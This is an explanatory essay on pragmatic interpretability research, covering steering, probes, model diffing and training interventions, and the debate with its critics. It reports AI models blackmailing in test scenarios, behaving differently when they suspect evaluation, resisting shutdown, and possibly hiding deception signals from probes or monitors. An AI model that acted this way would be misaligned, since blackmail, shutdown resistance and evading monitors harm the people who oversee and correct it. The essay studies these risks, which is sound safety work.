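Suppose the model gets the right answer in 72 of 100 continuations that keep the sentence, and in 45 of 100 that start just before it. The sentence's importance is $0.72-0.45=0.27$. With samples this size, the margin of error is about 0.13, so the sentence almost certainly helped. A difference of 0.05 would be very weak evidence of that.

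This simple version can miss an essential sentence. If the model nearly always writes something equivalent when it starts again, the two probabilities will be almost the same. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, a paper with Nanda among its authors, dealt with this by counting only the continuations in which the replacement sentence $T_i$ had a different meaning. They also compared the full range of answers, so that a switch from one wrong answer to another would register:

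$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the sentence stays, $A'$ is the final answer when the model writes a new sentence instead, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much their distributions differ.

The researchers studied 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten maths problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A cruder method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer, had ranked calculations as most important. The difference makes sense, because a calculation can determine the answer even when an earlier plan had made that calculation inevitable.

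Resampling takes a lot of compute. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence means more than 14,000 per chain. Bogdan and colleagues also tried a measure based on the model's internals, using attention from later sentences to earlier ones. It picked out similar types of sentence, but its correlation with the resampling results was only 0.22. This gives some support to the general picture, but the correlation is far too weak for attention to replace resampling.

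In 2025, the team mostly put off studying models that reason in vectors. By June 2026, its own company had such a model, DiffusionGemma, which refines its text over many steps and passes both vectors and tokens from one step to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma and Why It Matters*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues audited the model and found it about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma 4. They also found early evidence of behaviour specific to diffusion, such as reasoning out of chronological order.

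### Helping evaluators and other safety researchers

Evaluation awareness is the clearest case where another area of safety needs help from interpretability. According to *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness*, it prevented the evaluator Apollo Research from fully completing its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Steering offers a way around the problem when more realistic tests stop working. In the Apollo talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when evaluation awareness was removed and decreased when it was added.

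Anthropic already uses model internals in this way when it audits models before release. It steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google DeepMind notes a similar result in a Claude Opus system card. Steering may expose a problem that the test had hidden in a model that behaves perfectly, but if a model already misbehaves because it thinks it is solving a puzzle, better behaviour after steering would be only weak evidence that it is aligned.

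The team also wanted to use model diffing, which compares a model before and after a change, to show safety researchers what their techniques had done. In another of the June posts, Google DeepMind describes an agent that looks for differences in behaviour between two models. The agent can write its own prompts and send them to both models for up to ten rounds, and it is instructed to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. Across 50 starting prompts, it found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne", and that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons.

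To check the agent against known answers, the team gave one model a secret rule, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever a prompt contained quotation marks. The agent often worked out all or part of the rule, and was better at identifying the behaviour than its trigger. It failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female, reporting several differences that seemed real, such as shorter answers with less formatting, but never the intended one. The team attributes the failure to the many side effects of that model's training. That explanation is reasonable, but a real model with a hidden goal could have side effects too.

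The agent never looks inside either model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), an earlier paper that Nanda co-wrote, had found that a method based on a language model and one based on SAEs performed about equally well overall, with different strengths. The team presents its agent as a proof of concept and recommends trying such tools on real problems next.

Other researchers have been training models to put activations into words. In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a language model takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. It could extract a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word without saying it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from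 the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information, but a person could still misread it. Nanda and collaborators have since built WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that test how well such tools read a model's intermediate steps.

### Probes in Gemini

The third route is part of AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a possibly misaligned model without letting it do serious harm. Interpretability would mainly contribute monitors that need little compute. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so a company can run it on everything and use a more compute-intensive monitor only when the probe's result is inconclusive.

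The team first tried using interpretability to detect misuse by people. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to detect because they look a lot like ordinary security work.

Their main problem was length. A simple linear probe scores every token and takes the average, so a short malicious request gets lost in a prompt that also contains hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. Training on long prompts helped, but it cost 22 times as much. The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. Their chosen design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps only the highest:

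$$\text{score}=\max_t\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the weight the probe gives it. One suspicious passage is now enough for the probe to flag a prompt of any length.

| | False alarms on long, ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging linear probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
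| Chosen probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and a monitor that often interrupts innocent users is useless. The chosen probe can therefore have a low overall error and still miss over 40% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Flash does slightly better than the best probes in the paper's full results, although the paper in places describes those probes as better than the language models. The probes' real advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

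When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones to Flash, the pair made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in publicly available versions of Gemini. This is the team's clearest success by its own standard, because people outside interpretability research adopted the work for a real product.

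These probes succeeded at a narrower problem than the one in the companion post. They monitor users' prompts, not the model's own output, and they don't stop attackers who keep adapting. Probes for deception are still at the research stage. Training a probe to detect scheming would require reliable examples of scheming, and the team had found serious conceptual problems with the obvious ways of getting them.

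### Changing what a model learns

The fourth route uses a model's internals during training. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples sometimes changes a model much more broadly than developers wanted. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. As a proxy task, Google DeepMind suggested changing what a model learns from such examples without altering the examples or the training objective.

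Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is one attempt. Researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. They then fine-tune the model as usual, but remove those directions from the activations $h$ every time the model processes an example:

$$h\leftarrow h-VV^\top h$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the unwanted concept, so the formula deletes that part of the activations and leaves the rest unchanged. The model can't use the concept to fit the training examples, so it has to fit them another way. After training, the researchers run the model without this deletion. If the method works, the model has learned the narrow task without the unwanted generalisation.

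A separate paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), gives strong evidence that this kind of intervention can work. Removing a small set of directions throughout fine-tuning produced a model that gave no broadly misaligned answers and had a mean alignment score of 92.4, against 34.0 for a model fine-tuned normally. Removing a control set of the same size at the same layers made almost no difference, but the comparison is imperfect because the control directions may have carried less of the model's activity to begin with.

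Google DeepMind expects strong enough training pressure to break any intervention of this kind. It is most hopeful about gently nudging a model towards one of two solutions that are about equally easy for it to learn. CAFT has not become a production tool, and Google DeepMind thinks a method would need to be very successful before a developer rebuilt its training systems to use it.

The main alternative to using interpretability is better training data, and most of the team's own work in 2026 took that approach. Google DeepMind compared finished Gemini models with versions that had only had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The two behaved very similarly on safety tests, so the example answers are an obvious place to intervene. In a later post, Google DeepMind describes training Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic documents about the good traits it was supposed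 to have.

Improving training data can take more than deleting the bad examples. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, using answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model showed two of Gemini's behaviors: blackmailing in the contrived test scenario and expressing doubt that the year was 2026. The researchers identified the 540 prompts that had led to role-play and the 734 that had led to a mention of a date. Deleting the role-play prompts had almost no effect on blackmail, and deleting the date prompts had almost no effect on doubts about the year. Keeping the prompts but using answers from other models removed each behavior.

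A fair test of CAFT would therefore compare it with replacing the suspect answers, because deleting them is a weak baseline. Replacement should be hard to beat when developers have another model without the bad habit that can write the new ones. Using a model's internals looks more promising when the model behaves well in training but badly elsewhere, because its answers to the training examples are already good.

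## What did critics object to, and how well do the replies hold?

Critics of the December posts disagree with each other. Some think the team gave up on full understanding too soon, and at least one thinks the field should never have committed so heavily to it. Most of the argument took place within three weeks, in comments on the posts and in response essays.

### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

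In a comment, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to how the team chooses problems. He thinks asking researchers about their theory of change, their comparative advantage and the payoff within ten years steers them away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

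The Google DeepMind team had expected this objection and conceded a good deal of it, granting that undirected work might produce the most important insights and that short time limits might sacrifice some of them. It replied that recognizing a great idea is harder than persevering with one. A time limit forces researchers to decide whether to continue, and they can still stay with a hard problem by spending two weeks on each of several approaches. Since curiosity-driven science already appeals to most researchers, the team thought the next researcher should probably lean away from it.

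This answer depends on how many future breakthroughs look promising early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one speculative project in 20 would produce a breakthrough after six months, and nobody knows which. Running all 20 to the end takes 120 months of work per breakthrough. Now suppose researchers drop any project that doesn't look promising after two weeks, and that half of the future breakthroughs and a tenth of the duds look promising by then. The 20 trials take 10 months, and the average of 2.4 projects that continue take another 13. This yields an average of half a breakthrough in 23 months, or one per 46 months. With the other numbers unchanged, the two-week limit does harm only if fewer than about 18% of future breakthroughs look promising by then. The figure could be that low for the greatest discoveries, and good ideas may be too scarce for anyone to try 20 of them. For more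 ordinary research, the team's answer seems sound.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argued for curiosity with a story about glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were grinding their finest glass into spectacles, work that Bau compares to pragmatic interpretability. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope that magnified twenty times. Venice's senators saw its military value for spotting ships and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no military use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

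A reader objected that Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his day, so he had a good reason to look up. Bau agreed, revised the essay, and added that he was not recommending idle musing. In the revised version, Galileo looks quite like a researcher on one of the team's exploratory projects, with a new tool, an important question and an observation that could help answer it. Bau and the team still differ, mostly in their aims. Bau wants researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use. Google DeepMind accepts that North Stars matter less to people who want scientific understanding for its own sake, but thinks they should still test their insights on something objective.

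Curiosity about neural networks has also had practical results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, lists cases where understanding networks helped people build better ones. For instance, the discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text, led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual transformer design. But these are gains in capability, so they don't answer the concern of another commenter, who asked Ngo whether scientific curiosity had caused humanity's trouble with AI in the first place. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, and that the field paused this effort when it turned to scaling up deep learning. He admitted that it's easy to find such explanations after the fact.

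The most awkward case for the DeepMind team's advice is its own post's main example of a focused project, the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That work came from Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic, which works differently. Lindsey's team picks an interesting question or behaviour, tries various tools until it understands what is going on, and uses an objective task mainly as a final check. The Sonnet work began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, which turned out to make it blackmail more.

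Nobody should have aimed for that result, because tuning a steering method to produce blackmail would not have shown how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The sensible target was to suppress evaluation awareness without tuning for the misbehaviour rate. But even that target gave too little guidance, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out any blackmail, and the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand why.

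Another project with Lindsey, led by Christina Lu, started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal. They had nothing specific to test until they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent being the assistant. They could then test, for example, whether holding the model at the assistant end of that direction makes it harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit with one extension might well have ended the project.

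Google DeepMind attributes this success to two advantages that most researchers lack. Lindsey's team is among the first to look inside each new frontier model, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks, and it has very good taste in choosing what to follow up. The point about access is convincing, but the one about taste is harder to act on, because researchers mostly find out whether they have it by following their curiosity for longer than Google DeepMind recommends.

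### Does engineering reduce risk without deep understanding?

Ngo also complained more broadly that much of AI safety had settled for small improvements and no longer aspired to solve alignment, writing that everyone seemed to have "given up". Google DeepMind says in its post that it has technically given up on complete reverse-engineering, but that it feels great about its actual goal of making AGI go well. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people simply believe such improvements can greatly reduce the risk. Shah is not neutral, since the post thanks him for being right about many of its points early on.

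Ngo then clarified what he wanted by separating science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, from engineering, which tries to make models more aligned by whatever works, and from work that mainly persuades politicians and company leaders. He saw ambitious interpretability as an attempt at science, and pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering that might turn out to be mostly persuasion. A project to stop models acting differently in tests, for example, could become part of a method for fixing models, or it could just supply better evidence that they need fixing.

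So far the drift Ngo feared is only partly visible. The team has done engineering in its research on probes, which informed the monitors Google runs on Gemini, and in its 2026 experiments with training data, in which it tries to change how models behave. Its study of how Gemini interprets test scenarios is closer to Ngo's description, because it helps people read test results but doesn't change the model.

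Ngo argues that people can count on their work doing good only if they are attempting something principled. He named just two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him, mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents), and was unsure whether most of the rest helps, harms or cancels out. He thinks humanity will have been lucky if engineering reduces the risk. He puts the chance of disaster below 50%, and does not hold the view Shah first attributed to him, that everyone dies unless someone works out intelligence from first principles. Shah thinks engineering clearly helps on average, although he sees at least a 10% chance that any given group in AI safety makes things worse.

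Shah found Ngo's two views hard to combine, because he expects success in complex situations to follow a logistic curve. Let $x$ stand for how well the world has prepared and $P$ for the chance that things go well:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad \frac{dP}{dx}=P(1-P)$$

The slope is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, but only about 0.05 when it is 95%. Anyone who thinks the outcome is uncertain should therefore expect many small improvements to help.

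The argument depends on researchers being able to tell which way they are pushing $x$, which Ngo doubts. Shah recognized this gap and called the doubt an exotic view. He also noted that small improvements would do little if the outcome were already nearly settled, even if people didn't know which way. Neither offered evidence on how often safety engineering backfires. Shah's logic is stronger, since uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms is a reason to check particular projects, not to reject engineering as a whole. But a project can meet all of the team's criteria and still do harm, for instance by giving a company false confidence in a model.

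### Will shallow fixes last?

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, gave a more practical reason to keep trying for full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that people who know why a fix works can better predict when it will stop working. He compares working without that knowledge to repairing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. He says many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and their users are just hoping they last long enough.

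Google DeepMind replies that if AGI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's models. It adds that if they don't, researchers used to studying the newest models will adapt, and much traditional interpretability wouldn't have carried over anyway. An earlier essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues that interpretability would be worth investing in even if it only helped with powerful systems short of superintelligence. These are good reasons to build fixes that may not last, but they don't address Gao's concern that a fix may fail without warning. The team has already seen one explanation fail to carry over, since the clearer instructions that stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown did not always work on OpenAI's Codex models.

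Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. One of his tests is to write explanations of when each part of a model becomes active, use the explanations to predict the activations, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real ones. If the explanations are right, the model should work as well as before. Another test concerns circuits, the small parts of a network that supposedly produce a behaviour. Researchers replace every activation $a_i$ outside the circuit $C$ with its average over a collection of texts $D$, and see whether the model can still do the task:

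$$a_i\leftarrow\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[a_i(x)]\quad\text{for every } i\notin C$$

The choice of $D$ matters because examples of a single task tend to look alike, so averages over them can still contain information about how to do the task. Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI instead averaged over the whole range of pretraining text, which makes the test somewhat harder to pass.

They applied this test to what they call sparse circuits. They trained new models from scratch with most connections set to zero, so that each part interacts with only a few others. Gao compares the resulting circuits with a well-known one from 2022 for a simple behaviour in an ordinary model. The 2022 circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and leaves out the MLP layers, the network's other main component. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar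 complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand one of them in a day.

The reduction is impressive, but some of it comes from changing the model instead of explaining an existing one. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, though he guesses that the techniques could extend to existing models. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much less readable than those in the chosen circuits. The method can't scale to frontier models by itself, and Gao's milestone is a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018. He hopes that recurring patterns in it would show researchers how to interpret GPT-2.

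Gao's tests are better than the reconstruction scores that disappointed the DeepMind team, because they check whether a human-readable explanation accounts for what the model does. But every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Nobody knows what score on those would be enough to catch a scheming model, and SAE research had the same problem.

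A commenter on Gao's essay questioned whether full understanding is possible at all, arguing that an AI takes in more of reality's detail than a human mind can hold. Even being able to answer any particular question, given enough time, would require knowing the whole model, because being sure of an answer means showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. A defender of ambitious work could aim instead for answers that are not certain but are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter thought that obstacles such as self-repair make even this hard, and wondered why anyone would still call that goal ambitious.

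This objection is stronger against the slogan than against the research. The same commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them were more likely than pragmatic ones to carry over to very different systems. Gao himself acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible. A method that provides partial understanding could still warn people when a fix is about to fail.

Another commenter on Gao's essay warned that if developers train a model against a shallow internal sign of deception, they reward it for hiding the sign as well as for being honest. Using the sign only to choose between methods slows this down, but it still selects for models that hide it. With a deeper understanding, developers might find the cause of the deception and fix it there, using a signal that is harder to fool. A third commenter feared that a capable model could in effect encrypt its thoughts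 and pass every test.

The danger is greatest when a signal shapes training. It is much smaller for Google's misuse probes, which check users' prompts for bad intentions, and for steering a finished model during an audit. Nobody has yet shown that ambitious methods would resist concealment any better, and the commenter who raised the point said only that they may.

### Which proxies predict future systems?

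Even people who accepted the focus on tasks disagreed about which tasks to use. The team prefers to explore problems that arise naturally in current models and is wary of model organisms. A commenter on the December post argued for the reverse, saying that future systems will be costly to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming, so studying model organisms built to have those properties might predict future systems better than studying ordinary models.

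The commenter's example was the prefill attack, which is good at extracting secrets from today's models, perhaps because they don't watch for it. Researchers could test this explanation by describing prefill attacks in a model's prompt or training it on documents about them. This test might reverse the ranking of methods seen in more natural settings.

Nanda replied that he supported building a model to test one specific thing that people expect of future systems. He doubted only that discoveries made by playing around with such a model would generalise. The commenter largely accepted this, but still wanted research on methods to focus more on model organisms. Nanda said he would much prefer a real model whenever a good proxy exists in one, giving evaluation awareness in Sonnet as an example.

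The two sides ended up close together, and the commenter's experiment seems worth doing under either view. It also exposes a weakness in trying simple methods first. Researchers try another method when a simple one visibly fails. But a model that recognises a prefill attack could answer with a plausible false secret, and the researchers might stop there. Testing the method on a model organism with a known secret would reveal the mistake.

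A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to the practice of comparing interpretability work with simple methods. It argues that working with a model's internals takes extra effort, and reviewers then judge the result against methods that avoid that effort. Projects survive if they beat a baseline, whether or not they teach anyone anything. This could happen if people applied the standard carelessly, but the team's actual advice is less strict, because it asks for such comparisons mainly when a project offers a new method.

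### Should the field have seen it coming?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for pivoting openly but said the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety, and he blamed its long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. According to Glitchwire's *Rethinking Mechanistic Interpretability in AI*, Hendrycks has also argued that reverse-engineering models neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit has not delivered on its central promise.

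Hendrycks deserves credit for taking this position years before the evidence on SAEs came in. But he left the subject off a list, which is not the same as predicting how it would fail, and his scepticism covered more than the team has abandoned, since the team still uses probes, steering vectors and SAEs. Nanda still thinks the ambitious programme was worth trying. His view and Hendrycks's are compatible if the mistake was in how many people worked on the programme, which is close to the reason the team gave for moving away from SAEs.

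### Training an AI to do the understanding

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt argues that pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simpler parts, and that the ambitious approach is very indirect and may be impossible. He proposes combining the two approaches by training an AI assistant to understand the model, using a task it can do well only if it learns something important about the model's internal structure.

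His example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, which has two parts. An encoder $E$ reads the model's activations $a$ and compresses them into a short list of active concepts. A decoder $D$ sees only that list and has to predict the text $y$ that the model produces. In simplified form, the two parts train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log p_D(y\mid E(a))\big],\qquad E(a)\ \text{sparse}.$$

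The first round of training uses a large amount of web text and no human labels. The second teaches the decoder to answer a user's questions about the model. The decoder has access to the activations only through concepts that a person can inspect, so its answers have to draw on those concepts.

An SAE's training rewards concepts that help reconstruct the activations, whether or not those details affect the model's behaviour, whereas the decoder's training rewards concepts that help predict behaviour. Predicting behaviour is closer to what a safety researcher wants to know. Steinhardt also suggests replacing the list with something more structured, such as logical formulas, and rewarding the assistant when its answers help a person, or a model standing in for one, make correct judgements.

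Steinhardt expects that with enough data and a large enough assistant, the assistant would come to understand the model completely. This is optimistic, because this kind of training rewards a concept according to how much it improves predictions on the training text, and a hidden goal that affects one output in a million barely improves them. SAEs have a similar weakness, since they tend to miss rare directions. An assistant can also give a fluent answer that is wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes this complaint about natural language autoencoders, which also put activations into words, because a reader can't trace an explanation back to the part of the activation behind it. Steinhardt's short list of concepts makes such tracing easier, but a person still has to check that the concepts mean what they appear to mean.
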